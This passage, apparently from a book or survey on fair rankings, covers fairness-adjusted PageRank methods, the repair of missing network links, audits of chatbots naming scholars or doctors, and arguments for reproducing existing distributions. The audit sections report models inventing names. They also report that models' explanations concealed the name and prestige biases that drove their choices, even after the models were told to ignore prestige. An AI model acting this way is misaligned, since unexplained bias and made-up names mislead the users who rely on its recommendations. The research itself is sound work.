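Two students who meet should both report the contact, so the diaries could be used to estimate how many contacts people had forgotten. Girls had left out an estimated 39% of their contacts with boys, and boys had left out 53% of their contacts with girls. When Shen and colleagues adjusted the ranking for these omissions, four of the top ten were girls.

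The exact figures deserve some caution because the analysis left out two biology classes in which boys and girls mixed more, and it assumed that students forgot contacts but never invented them. Still, much of the gap at the top seems to have come from how students recorded their contacts. A ranking that reproduced the recorded links would also have reproduced the errors caused by boys forgetting contacts.

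## Adjusting a network ranking to reach a chosen share

PageRank gives the minority in the running example network about 13% of the total score, and a designer who wants a different share can adjust the algorithm. In *Fairness-Aware PageRank*, Tsioutsiouliklis, Pitoura and colleagues (2021) call a version of PageRank φ-fair if it gives the protected group exactly the fraction φ of the total score.

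The designer can set φ to any value between 0 and 1. In the running example, 0.2 would match the minority's share of the people, 0.105 would match its share of the links, and 0.5 would be an equal split between the groups. Setting φ to 0.105 would lower the minority's score, since PageRank already gives it more than that.

The definition also works for part of a network. A designer could require that women hold 30% of the total score of authors at one conference, whatever their share in the rest of the network.

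Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues measure the loss from an adjustment by summing the squared differences between the original scores and the new ones. This treats the original scores as the useful ones, so a designer who thinks they are distorted need not count every change as a loss.

### Changing where the walker restarts

If the random walker restarts more often at minority members than at others, it spends more time among them. The final scores are a weighted average of the scores that would result from always restarting at one person, with the restart probabilities as weights, so it is easy to calculate the probabilities that give the minority a chosen share.

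Suppose the minority in some network would get 45% of the score if the walker restarted only at minority members, and 6% if it restarted only at majority members. If a fraction x of the restarts go to the minority, its share is 0.45x + 0.06(1 − x), which equals 0.20 when x ≈ 0.36. In the running example, these shares are about 32% and 8%, so half of the restarts would have to go to the minority, instead of the usual fifth, for it to reach 20%.

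This method can reach φ only if some person, used as the sole restart point, would give the group φ or more, and some person would give it φ or less. It almost certainly cannot produce an equal split in the running network, because even a minority member whose contacts all belonged to the minority would, as the sole restart point, give the group only a little over 40%.

Within the reachable range, many patterns of restarts usually produce the same share, and the method picks the one with the smallest loss. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues tested it on a network of 13,015 computer scientists linked by co-authorship, where women are 17% of the authors and get 16% of the PageRank score. They compared it with a benchmark that ignores the links, takes an equal amount of score from each member of one group and gives an equal amount to each member of the other. For targets up to 30%, the method's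 loss was close to the benchmark's. From 40% the loss rose steeply, because restarting at very few of the authors would give women that large a share, and the method had to send all the restarts to those few.

### Making everyone pass on a fixed share

Another family of methods, which Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues call locally fair, makes every person pass a fraction φ of their score to the protected group and the rest to the other group. Restarts follow the same split. Suppose φ is 0.5 and someone has one minority contact and four majority contacts. In the simplest version, the minority contact gets half of what this person passes on, and each majority contact gets an eighth. In another version, each of the five contacts gets an eighth, and the remaining three eighths go to minority members elsewhere in the network.

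Every step of the walk now leads to the minority with probability φ, so the group's total is exactly φ, for any φ. The method is also fair from every starting point, meaning that even if the walker always restarts at the same node, the minority gets a share φ of the score it then distributes. A ranking can look fair overall without having this property. In a network of 92 books on US politics, linked when the same people buy them, left-leaning books are 47% of the books and get 46% of the score. But if the walker always restarts at one left-leaning book, left-leaning books usually get at least 80% of the score it then distributes. If it always restarts at one right-leaning book, they usually get 20% or less. This matters for personal recommendations, which often start from one user or item. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues prove that a method is fair from every starting point only if it is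 locally fair.

The rule overrides people's own choices, and the resulting loss is high in homophilic networks. With φ = 0.2 in the running network, a majority member with sixteen majority contacts and one minority contact would pass 20% of their score to the minority contact instead of 6%. A minority member with four contacts in each group would pass 80% to the majority contacts instead of 50%. So the rule weakens the links between minority members, although its purpose is to raise their total score.

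### Reweighting existing links

Wang, Zhou and Gionis (2026), in *Fairness-aware PageRank via Edge Reweighting*, object to changing the restarts because in personalised rankings the restarts represent the user's interests. Their method adds no links and changes only the weights of existing ones. A social network could do this by showing its users more posts from some of their contacts. A program calculates which weight changes would bring the groups' shares closest to their targets, makes a small adjustment and repeats.

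Only the overall totals have to be fair, so the changes can be smaller than under the local rule. In the running network, minority members' links could stay as they are if majority members passed an average of 12.5% of their score to minority contacts instead of 6%. But more than a third of majority members have no minority contact, so the others would have to pass on about 20%.

The method may not reach the target. With the usual settings, the restarts alone give a 20% minority 3% of the score, and no reweighting can move its share below 3% or above 88%. The actual links narrow this range, and the program can get stuck at a solution that is not the best one.

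Wang and colleagues report that their method changed the order within each group very little. On a network built from news recommendation data, the rank correlation between the old and new orders, where 1 means no change, was between 0.88 and 0.998, depending on the target. For four earlier methods, it was between about 0.79 and 0.83.

A method that adds no new links can still remove existing ones by reducing their weights to zero. When Wang and colleagues tried to cut one faction's share from 52% to 10% in a friendship network of 34 karate club members, the program removed a large proportion of the links within that faction. A version that limits the change to each link removed fewer but ended further from the target. Wang and colleagues warn that such methods could be used to suppress content deliberately and recommend independent audits.

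### FairRARI

Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairRARI*, leave the restarts and links alone and adjust the scores during the calculation. Their algorithm repeats two steps until the scores settle:

1. Run one ordinary round of PageRank, in which people pass their scores along their links.
2. Move the scores to the nearest set that meets the fairness condition. If the condition is a total for each group, this means adding the same amount to every member of a group, or subtracting it without going below zero.

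FairRARI enforces the condition at the end of every round, so the result meets the target for any φ and any number of groups. A fixed addition in each round works like extra restarts, so in the example network with a target of 20%, the result would be the same as sending half the restarts to the minority, spread evenly among its members. But the additions can also be negative, so FairRARI can reach shares that changing the restarts cannot.

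Kariotakis and Konar also try to prove that the rounds always converge and that the result is optimal under the fairness condition, but both proofs have gaps. The convergence proof relies on a round of PageRank never increasing the distance between two sets of scores, but the distance can increase when many people link to the same person. The optimality proof relies on the algorithm's correction being the same as the optimal one in the theorem, but the algorithm adds equal amounts for all members of a group, whereas the optimum would add more for members with more links. The test results do not depend on either proof.

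The FairRARI experiments covered 22 networks, some with four groups, and measured the fraction of the total score that each method moved between nodes. By this measure, FairRARI stayed close to the benchmark that ignores links. When the target equalled the group's original share, FairRARI changed nothing, while the earlier methods typically moved about half of the score. FairRARI added at most 10% to PageRank's running time.

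The benchmark can reduce many scores to zero, a serious drawback that this measure doesn't capture. When Kariotakis and Konar raised one group's share to 90% in the network of political books, the benchmark gave 37 of the other group's 49 books a score of zero, while FairRARI left none at zero.

FairRARI can also guarantee chosen people a minimum score. In the running example, a minimum of 0.05% of the total score for each minority member would use up half of a 20% group share, and a minimum of 0.1% would force all 200 members to have the same score. A minimum doesn't always help those at the bottom, because it protects only the people the designer chooses. In one set of tests, Kariotakis and Konar applied it to the best-connected 1% of a group, guaranteeing them at least 25% of the network's total score between them. With a group share of 30%, the other 99% of the group would have had at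 most 5%.

### The same total with different top tens

A group can reach its chosen share even if only a few of its members gain. Suppose the minority's share in the example network rises from 13% to 20%, and two members receive all seven percentage points. Each would have at least 35 times the average score, and they would rank first and second, while the other 198 minority members would gain nothing.

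Spreading the increase evenly doesn't guarantee a fair top ten either. The benchmark would give the two groups the same average score, but by a rough calculation the top ten would contain one minority member or none, because majority members' scores would still vary more. Sending half the restarts to the minority would also equalise the averages, but it would probably put two or three minority members in the top ten, because links from minority members would be worth more and the minority's scores would therefore vary more.

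Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues found an even larger difference in the co-authorship network:

| Method | Women's share of the score | Women in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original PageRank | 16% | 0 (the first is in place 22) |
| Changed restarts | 30% | 1 |
| Locally fair, simplest version | 30% | 5 |

The changed restarts produced a top ten close to the original because the method minimises the loss. Neither list has the three women that a 30% share of places would require. A designer who cares about the first ten places has to check them directly, and could re-rank the list with a rule such as FA\*IR's.

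Kariotakis and Konar measured each group's share of the score held by the highest-ranked few per cent. FairRARI was generally close to the target, while earlier methods often overshot or undershot it. But this measure is based on scores instead of places, and 1% of a network of 9,500 users is 95 people, far more than most readers would look at.

### Repairing missing links

Shen and colleagues propose a procedure for a different problem. They assume that the recorded network is missing links, possibly more for one group than for another, as in the French contact diaries. The procedure is meant to recover the ranking by true degree, whatever share of the places that gives each group.

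A single record can't show how many links are missing, because a forgotten contact looks the same as no contact. Anyone who has only one must assume, for example, that the record is accurate, or that the groups are equally connected and any recorded difference is an error. Shen and colleagues instead use two independent records of the same network, or one in which both people report each contact.

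For example, suppose the running network has 800 links between the groups, and each of two records misses 40% of them at random:

1. Each record shows about 480 links, and about 384 links appear in only one of the two records.
2. Half of 384, divided by 480, is 0.4, which is the rate at which links go missing.
3. Dividing 480 by the remaining 0.6 gives the true number, 800.

The same calculation works for the links within each group. If only links between the groups went missing, the minority's recorded share of the link ends would be 8.8%, and the repair would bring it back to 10.5% but no higher. The ten people with the highest true degree would still almost certainly all belong to the majority.

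The procedure uses the repaired figures to estimate the minority's share at every depth of the true ranking. It then fills a new list from the top. For each position, it chooses the group that keeps the minority's share closest to the estimate and adds that group's best-connected remaining member. The order within each group still follows the recorded links, so someone whose contacts were unusually forgetful remains ranked too low.

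In simulations, Shen and colleagues compared this repaired ranking with the uncorrected one and with one that gave each group its population share throughout. When missing links hid a true advantage for the minority, the repaired ranking was closest to the true ranking. When no links were missing and the true ranking was not proportional, imposing population shares made the ranking worse.

The procedure assumes that the two records are independent. If people forget the same brief encounters both times, the records agree too often and the procedure underestimates how many links are missing. It also assumes that all links of the same type are equally likely to be missing, which is false if popular people forget more of their contacts. Like Shen and colleagues' theorem, it assumes a dense network, so it suits a high school better than a large social network.

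## What language models do when asked to name people

People now ask chatbots questions such as "Who are the leading experts in this field?" and get a list of names. A recruiting site or a network ranking starts with a known pool of candidates and a score for each. A language model answering from memory instead generates names from patterns in its training text, so there is no pool or set of scores for an auditor to inspect, and no way to see who narrowly missed the list.

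A language model asked to list people can invent them, which a system that sorts a database can't do. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) tested how well models recall scholars' co-authors. DeepSeek R1 answered one request with invented names, which it labelled "hypothetical examples". Its answer to another was that it had no access to academic databases. The invented names were Indian, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, among others, so an audit that counted them would have found the list very diverse.

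A model can also give different names each time it is asked the same question. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, repeatedly asked 22 models to name physicists. Depending on the model, 63% to 93% of the names matched a real author in their database. Two consecutive answers to the same prompt shared, on average, 14% to 61% of their names. The answers therefore resemble a stochastic ranking whose probabilities nobody chose.

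### Comparing a list with a population

Audits of these lists usually take four steps:

1. Choose a reference population. Espín-Noboa and Méndez used everyone who published in the journals of the American Physical Society (APS) between 1893 and 2020.
2. Match each name on the list to a record in the database, and leave out names without a match.
3. Infer each person's perceived gender and ethnicity from the name, and look up their publications and citations.
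4. Compare the make-up of the list with that of the population.

The matching is generous, because a name counts as real if anyone in the database has it, even if the model's answer referred to someone else. Inferring ethnicity is the least reliable step. In a later audit with the same main title, *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled 100 researchers by name alone and agreed on only 64. Results on ethnicity therefore deserve less confidence than results on gender.

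The comparison also doesn't depend on the order of the names. Like the top-k share, it would be the same if all the women were at the bottom of the list.

### Parity and diversity

Espín-Noboa and Méndez built a benchmark, LLMScholarBench, that scores the make-up of a list in two ways:

parity = 1 − ½ × the sum, over all categories, of |share of the list − share of the population|

diversity = −(the sum, over all categories, of share of the list × log of that share) / log(number of categories)

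The parity formula subtracts the total variation distance, which is the fraction of the list that would have to change category to match the population. Diversity is a normalized entropy, which is 0 if everyone on the list belongs to one category and 1 if all categories have equal shares.

The two measures conflict whenever the population is uneven. Suppose it is 20% women, as in the running example's minority, and there are two categories:

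| Women on the list | Parity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 0 |

A list scores high on parity when its group shares match the population's, and high on diversity when the groups have equal shares. No list can maximize both unless the groups are the same size in the population. If women are a small enough share of the population, a list with no women can score higher on parity than a balanced one.

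Parity, like any measure based on absolute differences, ignores the direction of a gap. If the target is 20% women, a list with no women scores the same as one with 40%, so an auditor needs the actual shares to tell the two lists apart.

The benchmark has a third gender category, neutral, for names that both men and women commonly have. A list that is half women and half men therefore gets a diversity of 0.63, and a perfect score requires a third of the names to be neutral. Espín-Noboa and Méndez treat higher parity as better but give diversity no preferred direction, which in effect makes reproduction the standard. But in their discussion they write that representation goals should be "treated as design choices".

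### Three audits of scholar lists

Espín-Noboa has co-written three audits in this series. The first, *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Barolo, Valentin and colleagues, 2025), tested six open-weight models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mixtral families. The researchers asked for leading physicists, for physicists in a given field, period or career stage, and for scholars similar to a named person. They compared the answers with records from the American Physical Society (APS) and OpenAlex, an open database of research.

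For the audit of 22 models, Espín-Noboa and Méndez kept these tasks and added models such as DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5. They sent most prompts twice a day for 31 days in December 2025 and January 2026. They also tested whether users could change the outcome by adjusting the model's settings, rewording the request or using web search.

Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues extended the work to 43 models and six disciplines: biology, computer science, mathematics, physics, psychology and sociology. Their 2,160 prompts varied who was asking (a student or a recruiter, in one of five countries and three languages) and what they wanted (one, five or ten names, junior or senior, in a particular field). They ran each prompt ten times on each model, for a total of 928,800 queries, and 86% of these gave a usable answer. The reference population was 6.7 million researchers.

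Another measure, popularity, is the share of the named scholars who are in the top third of the population by citations or publications. A list that mirrored the population would score about 0.33. Unlike parity, popularity has a direction, because a higher score always means that more of the named scholars are prominent.

### Gender

Barolo and colleagues found that the models' lists replicated the predominance of men in physics. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues, summarizing that audit, describe an over-representation of men, which would mean the lists amplified the predominance. Reproduction seems the safer reading because it is how Barolo and colleagues describe their own finding.

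In the audit of 22 models, average gender parity was between 0.54 and 0.70, depending on the model. A shortage of women can't fully explain such low scores. Among the physicists in Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues' data whose names indicate a gender, about 24% are women, and a list with no women would still score 0.76 against such a population. Names that the software classed as neutral or could not classify probably account for some of the shortfall.

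Parity also depends on the length of the list. If a model drew names at random from a population that is 20% women, lists of one name would average a parity of 0.68 and lists of ten would average 0.90, although the draws would be equally fair. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues found that asking for ten names instead of one raised gender parity by about 0.20, and they attribute the increase to this arithmetic effect of list length.

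In *Who Gets Recommended?*, an audit outside the series, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 for 50 important papers and 50 important scholars in each of four areas of artificial intelligence. They found no gender bias in the lists of scholars, where the mix of men and women was almost the same as in a reference list.

For that reference list, Tian and colleagues had chosen 50 important scholars per area by citation counts and manual screening. The models therefore reproduced the gender mix of the most cited people. Sorting by citations often widens an existing gap, so the models' lists could still amplify the inequality among all researchers in the field. Lists of 50 are also too short to reveal moderate differences. A standard test would not find a significant difference between a list with 5 women and one with 10.

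### Ethnicity

The results for ethnicity are less consistent. Barolo and colleagues found that the models over-represented White physicists and under-represented Asian ones. In Tian and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o and GLM-4 named slightly fewer White scholars and slightly more Asian and Latino scholars than the reference list, but these differences were not statistically significant. The two audits used different models, fields and baselines, so it is unclear which of these explains the disagreement.

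Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues found that the country in the prompt had a large effect. When the prompt placed the user in Ecuador or South Africa instead of Germany, ethnic parity was about 0.12 lower. The lists for users in Japan were the least diverse in ethnicity and country, and the scholars on them were the most cited.

Some of this may be what the user wants, since a student in Japan looking for a supervisor may prefer one nearby. The audit counts a scholar who works in the user's country as correct on location, but it compares the list's ethnic mix with that of researchers worldwide. A list of local experts can therefore do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

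### Citation rank

Evidence of amplification is strongest for citations. Barolo and colleagues found that the models favoured highly cited and productive scholars. If people then read and cite whoever a chatbot names, preferential attachment would widen those scholars' lead.

Espín-Noboa and Méndez divided physicists by citations into the bottom half, the next 30%, the next 15% and the top 5%. Citation parity was between 0.31 and 0.44, lower than parity for gender or ethnicity. This means that 56% to 69% of the people on the average list would have to be in a different category for the list to match the population.

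The models also had trouble naming early-career physicists. Only about 15% of the names they gave fitted that request, compared with about 80% when the prompt asked for senior physicists. The APS records stop in 2020, so they leave out anyone who started publishing later, but a gap this large probably has other causes too.

In the audit of 43 models, lists of ten names had a citation parity of roughly 0.67, calculated from the reported effects. Ten names drawn at random would average about 0.8. The country in the prompt and the requested career stage affected how popular the named scholars were, but the prompt and the model together explained only 12% to 15% of the variation in popularity.

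Low citation parity is not obviously a fault. Full parity would require half of the "leading experts" to come from the less cited half of the field, which few people asking for leading experts would want. All authors are a reasonable baseline for gender, since gender isn't a criterion for expertise. For citations, a better baseline might be a pool of qualified authors, but someone would have to decide who is qualified without relying on citations.

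Tian and colleagues found that the papers the models recommended had fewer citations, on average, than the important papers in the reference list. This does not contradict the other audits, because the result depends heavily on the baseline. A paper can have far more citations than a typical paper in its field and still have fewer than the most cited ones.

### Trying to change the list

Users cannot retrain a model, but they can change a setting called temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. Randomness can make a conventional ranking fairer if a designer chooses the probabilities with that aim. Espín-Noboa and Méndez found that simply raising the temperature produced more varied names, fewer of them real, but hardly changed diversity or parity.

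Asking for a particular mix had more effect. They requested lists of 100 physicists with various conditions attached:

- A request for equal numbers by gender raised gender diversity and left gender parity almost the same, but a smaller proportion of the names were real.
- A request for women only lowered gender parity, as it must when women are a minority of the population, and it also lowered the proportion of real names.
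- A request for men only had little effect on the make-up of the list.
- A request for Black physicists only caused the largest fall in the proportion of real names among the conditions on ethnicity.
- A general request for a diverse list reliably improved only gender diversity.

These figures may overstate how many names the models invented, because some of the unmatched names could belong to real physicists who never published in an APS journal. Still, a user who asks a model to correct an imbalance has to check the names more carefully.

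Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested web search with two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The proportion of real names stayed high, with modest gains in some tests, but gender and ethnic diversity fell, and parity was mostly stable or slightly lower. They suggest this happened because senior scholars and those in richer countries are easier to find online.

### Changing only the name

In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) showed GPT-4o mini and six small open models sets of five fictitious family doctors and asked which one a patient should see. They randomly assigned each doctor a name that signalled a gender and an ethnicity, along with a patient rating, number of reviews, fee, years of experience and several other details. A model choosing at random would pick each doctor 20% of the time.

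In 40,068 answers, doctors with women's names were recommended 2.5 percentage points more often than doctors with men's names. If half of the doctors are women, women get about 53% of the recommendations. Compared with White names, the rate was 2.9 points higher for South Asian names, 2.8 points higher for Hispanic names and 1.3 points higher for Black names. East Asian names made no clear difference.

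These effects are small compared with that of the rating. A rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 added 31.4 points. Being fifth on the list instead of first subtracted 6.2 points, so position mattered more than the name. The models mentioned gender or ethnicity in at most 0.03% of their explanations, so reading the explanations would not have revealed these effects.

Different names that signalled the same gender and ethnicity had significantly different effects, so some of the gains may be due to particular names rather than to the groups. Gillani and Baig suggest that training meant to make the models fairer may have gone past neutrality, which would make the tilt a side effect and not a correction.

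Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, used a similar method to study prestige. They gave eight models ten computer science papers at a time and asked for the best match to a question. They then swapped details such as the authors, journal or conference, and citation counts between more and less prestigious papers, leaving titles and abstracts unchanged. The recommendation changed in 39% of cases. Some of these changes may be chance, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice, but the changes systematically favoured the papers that now looked more prestigious.

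Telling the models to ignore prestige removed references to it from their explanations much faster than it changed their choices, so the problem remained. In the three most advanced models, a mild version of the instruction even increased the number of changed recommendations.

### Why the two kinds of test can disagree

Comparing the people a model names with a population measures who becomes visible, while a randomized test measures whether a name changes the choice when everything else is equal. The two methods can give opposite results.

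Suppose every male doctor in a town has 400 reviews and every female doctor has 12. In Gillani and Baig's test, a woman's name added 2.5 points, but having 12 reviews instead of 400 took away 8.4. The models would therefore recommend women less often than men. A randomized test would show a tilt towards women's names even though women were under-represented in the recommendations compared with their share of the town's doctors.

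A comparison with real people cannot identify the cause of such a shortfall. Gillani and Baig point out that real doctors' characteristics are correlated, so an audit that asks a chatbot to name real doctors cannot separate the effect of a name from the effect of a rating. The shortage of women on a list of physicists could likewise come from their names, their citation counts or how much people have written about them.

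The researchers supply the candidates in the randomized test, so it doesn't measure which people a model would name from memory. It also takes ratings and citations as given, so a model that ignored names would pass even if the ratings reflected prejudice.

### Newer models

The newest models in the two larger audits of scholar lists date from 2025, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 with newer generations. Although the 43 models they tested differed greatly in size, Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues found that the choice of model accounted for only 2% to 7% of the explained variation in the four measures of parity and diversity they examined most closely. This gives some reason to expect similar patterns in newer models, but those models still need to be tested.

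Most tests of later models involve choosing among supplied candidates. Jinadu and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gillani and Baig ran a small pilot with four Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5). The models picked doctors with women's names 22% to 24% of the time and doctors with men's names 16% to 19% of the time. They picked East Asian names 31% to 36% of the time and White names 12% to 19% of the time, but the main test did not show this racial gap.

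The pilot is weak evidence because each model saw only 50 sets of doctors, and all four saw the same sets. If the doctors with East Asian names happened to have better ratings in those sets, all four models would show the same false preference.

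## The case for reproducing the baseline

Auditors who compare a chatbot's list of physicists with the population of physicists take an existing distribution as their standard, and so do network designers who rank people by their links. Defenders of this practice generally argue that a ranking should reflect the world as it is, and that changing the world is someone else's job. Four independent arguments support that position, and each requires a choice of which distribution to reproduce. In the running example, the choice is between the minority's 20% share of the people and its 10.5% share of the links.

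### Desert

1. People follow accounts and cite papers because they find them worthwhile.
2. A person's links therefore record how much attention that person has earned.
3. Attention should go to people in proportion to what they have earned.
4. So a ranking should give each group its share of the links.

Premise 3 has some philosophical support. *Epistemic Injustice and the Attention Economy* argues that failing to pay people the attention they are due is an injustice, partly because it reduces their influence on what others believe. But this claim doesn't establish how much attention anyone is due, so the argument depends mainly on premise 2.

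Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the true qualities that a decision maker cares about from the scores that the decision maker can observe. An employer cares how well applicants know the job but sees their years of experience. Since nobody can observe the true qualities, people have to make assumptions about them, and Friedler and colleagues describe two:

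- "What you see is what you get": the observed scores closely match the true qualities.
- "We're all equal": the groups have essentially the same true qualities, so a gap between their scores must come from somewhere else. On a second reading, the groups may differ, but only because of circumstances outside their control, so a decision maker should treat them as equal.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) shows why the choice matters. If the police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, arrest records will show a gap in reoffending even if both groups reoffend equally often. We can't tell from the records alone whether the groups actually reoffend at different rates.

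Equalizing outcomes puts the better-qualified group at a disadvantage if the groups really differ, and following the scores passes on any skew in them. The groups may differ and the scores may also be skewed, or neither may be true.

Shen and colleagues apply two assumptions to degree rankings, which order the members of a network by their number of links. If links reflect true importance, a ranking with few minority members can be fair. If the groups are equally important, any systematic departure from their population shares is unfair. The argument from desert needs the first assumption.

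In the running example, the first assumption is false because the two groups behave identically and differ only in size. Anyone who treats these links as earned has to believe that the average majority member deserves 2.1 times as much attention as the average minority member. If the attention a person deserved depended instead on the proportion of each group that links to them, with both groups counting equally, the average member of each group would deserve the same amount, and the minority would be due 20% of the attention.

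In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar compares the chance to reach an audience with the chance to get a job. Following John Rawls, he argues that access to an audience should depend on talent and effort but not on morally irrelevant factors. The size of a person's group looks like such a factor.

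A defender of links can reply that real links carry information simulated ones lack. Researchers usually cite a paper because they found it useful, so citation counts are better evidence than nothing, and nobody has tested the assumption of equality either. This argument is fair, though it is much stronger within a group than between groups. Links may show which of two majority members is more worth following, because both had the same people around them, but they are poor evidence that a majority member with 17 links is more worth following than a minority member with 8.

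Even accurate scores may not show what people have earned. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) distinguishes people's innate potential from the abilities they have developed by the time they are measured. Differences in schools, family income and connections can leave people with the same potential with very different abilities. If majority members write better posts because they went to better schools, the links they receive may reflect quality accurately but still depend heavily on luck.

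The usual reply is that a reader wants to know who is worth following now, but this defends the ranking by its usefulness to readers, not by what the ranked people deserve. Friedler and colleagues cite the economist John Roemer's view that people disagree mainly about when society should level the playing field. A defender could say that schools should do this and that a social network comes too late for it. Hertweck and colleagues also give two counterexamples to the idea that an unjust gap always calls for equal selection rates, so their point weakens the case for basing a ranking on links without proving the case for basing it on population shares.

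Even if links perfectly measured what people deserve, the argument would not justify sorting by them. Friedler and colleagues call a decision fair if people with similar true qualities get similar outcomes. They show that yes-or-no decisions cannot guarantee this, because nearly identical people can fall on either side of a cut-off. A top ten also has a cut-off, so it cannot guarantee this either.

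### Accuracy

1. People use rankings to learn about the world, including who is prominent in it.
2. If an operator changes the make-up of a ranking, some readers will form false beliefs.
3. Operators should not mislead their readers.
4. So a ranking should reproduce the actual distribution.

The argument is strongest when a ranking is meant to be factual, as a "most followed" list is. If an operator replaces the tenth most-followed account with a less-followed one, the list is false. But in the running network, an accurate list would almost certainly contain no minority members, and a reader who took it for a sample of the membership would be badly misled. A list with the minority's 10.5% or 20% share would not be a true "most followed" list. In this case accuracy requires sorting by links, which amplifies the inequality instead of reproducing it.

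Most rankings don't involve such a factual claim. A list of "accounts to follow" reflects a judgement about usefulness, and *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown 2023) argues that no such judgement can be neutral. It counts a search engine that aims at relevance as neutral only if no other value affects its ranking. But relevance has several dimensions. Suppose a curious child searches for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form and describes a little-known storm, while another covers the science briefly and describes Hurricane Katrina. The first is more informative, and the second deals with a more popular topic. The idea of relevance doesn't determine how much each dimension counts, so the operator has to use some other value to decide. Premise 2 assumes there is an unaltered ranking to compare with the altered one, and often there isn't.

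Phillips-Brown also offers a way to save part of the argument by distinguishing values that override relevance from values that complement it. If an operator buries a news story about a scandal to help a politician it favours, politics overrides relevance, and searchers can rightly complain. A value complements relevance when the operator uses it only to choose between equally relevant pages. In the running list, if the accounts in places 5 and 6 are equally worth following, swapping them misleads nobody. Moving a minority member above someone clearly more useful to the reader would need a stronger justification.

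This version of the argument supports ranking by relevance, but not preserving any group's share. Phillips-Brown notes that pages with dominant voices tend to attract more links than pages with minority voices, so a search engine that relies too heavily on links overestimates the relevance of the first and underestimates that of the second. In that case, the argument favors moving away from the link baseline to make the ranking more accurate.

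### No agreed ideal

1. To correct an unequal distribution, a designer needs a picture of the just one.
2. People disagree about what a just distribution would be, and no dataset records one.
3. Researchers can measure the actual distribution.
4. A ranking should follow a standard that people can define and check, so it should reproduce the actual distribution.

*Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (Urchs, Thurner and colleagues, 2025) argues that correcting historical inequalities requires a "perfect world" as a benchmark, that cultures and political value systems differ too much to define one, and that nobody could measure it anyway. The paper therefore calls a search system fair if its results accurately reflect real-world gender distributions without introducing, amplifying or reinforcing bias. Following a classification by Wachter and colleagues, it describes this approach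 as bias-preserving.

They applied the definition to German professors of computer science and of social work or social pedagogy. Their sample included every woman professor in these fields at Germany's universities of applied sciences, which focus on practical teaching, and a random sample of 50 professors for each other combination of gender, field and type of university. This gave 1,182 women and 200 men.

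For each professor, they searched Google for the name and institution and sorted the first 100 results into categories such as university pages, news media and research profiles. Men had more links in most categories, and more women than men had very few. Women's university pages don't explain the gap, because they were slightly more likely than men's to include a publication list (70% vs. 66%) and a CV (69% vs. 63%). Differences in how high the links appeared were small, and the paper reports them inconsistently, with men's research profiles ranking higher in one passage and women's in another.

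Urchs and colleagues also tested three publication databases, using 40 female and 40 male professors. They searched for every keyword these professors listed on their university pages and collected up to 1,000 results per search. Of the 48,541 publications they found, only 44 matched one of the 80 professors. That is far too few to compare women with men, and they treat this part as exploratory.

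They conclude that the systems show no overt discrimination but fall short of their definition, because the systems amplify existing disparities. The first conclusion seems reasonable, but the second is hard to support because the audit never measures the real-world gender distribution that the definition refers to. The Google sample is 86% women because of how the researchers drew it. For the databases, they use the group of 80 as the real-world reference, but they chose its even split themselves.

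The gap in Google links is also hard to interpret. Among the 80 professors, men generally reported more publications, so their larger number of links might reproduce a difference in output rather than amplify it. In the Google sample, 73% of the women but 25% of the men teach social work at universities of applied sciences. If these professors have fewer web pages about them than computer scientists do, some of the gap comes from field and type of institution.

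Urchs and colleagues had to choose a baseline, and the choice affects the argument for reproducing it. Comparing the number of links per professor treats equal visibility as the standard, while comparing links with publications would treat output as the standard. Both comparisons describe the real world. The paper also cites LinkedIn's re-ranker as an example of transforming existing inequalities instead of reproducing them. Yet the re-ranker also reproduces an existing distribution, the gender mix of the matching pool.

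Premise 1 is also too strong. A designer can often recognise an improvement without knowing the ideal. People who disagree about how many engineers should be women can still agree that a ranking should not repeat the effects of employers' prejudice. The problem with premise 4 is that people who disagree about which distribution is just also disagree about whether the present one is acceptable. Researchers can measure the present distribution, but that doesn't make it a less controversial target.

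Lazar responds to disagreement by aiming for goods that people want whatever their other goals, such as knowledge, the ability to act together and some recognition from others. But nobody can work out from these goods whether the minority should have 15% or 20% of the places. A measured share gives outsiders something to check and limits what an operator can get away with, which is probably the best thing to say for the argument. This advantage applies equally to the population and the links, since anyone with the data can count both. As worded, the definition probably favours the population, because a "gender distribution" is most naturally a count of women and men. A designer who starts from links would then see a list made to that definition as a correction.

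### Authority

1. Whoever decides how a ranking divides attention has power over the people it ranks and the people who read it.
2. Using such power to reshape society requires a mandate from those it affects.
3. A private company has no such mandate.
4. So a company should leave the distribution of attention as it finds it.

Lazar accepts most of the premises, and calls it objectionable for a private company to decide what deserves attention. Lazar also thinks users' consent doesn't give the company a mandate, because people who leave a dominant network lose access to everyone on it, and some of the harms fall on people who never joined. For Lazar, the best source of authority is a democratic government that sets broad aims and stays out of day-to-day decisions. Until such a system exists, a company can act on the weaker ground that it is competent and nobody else is available.

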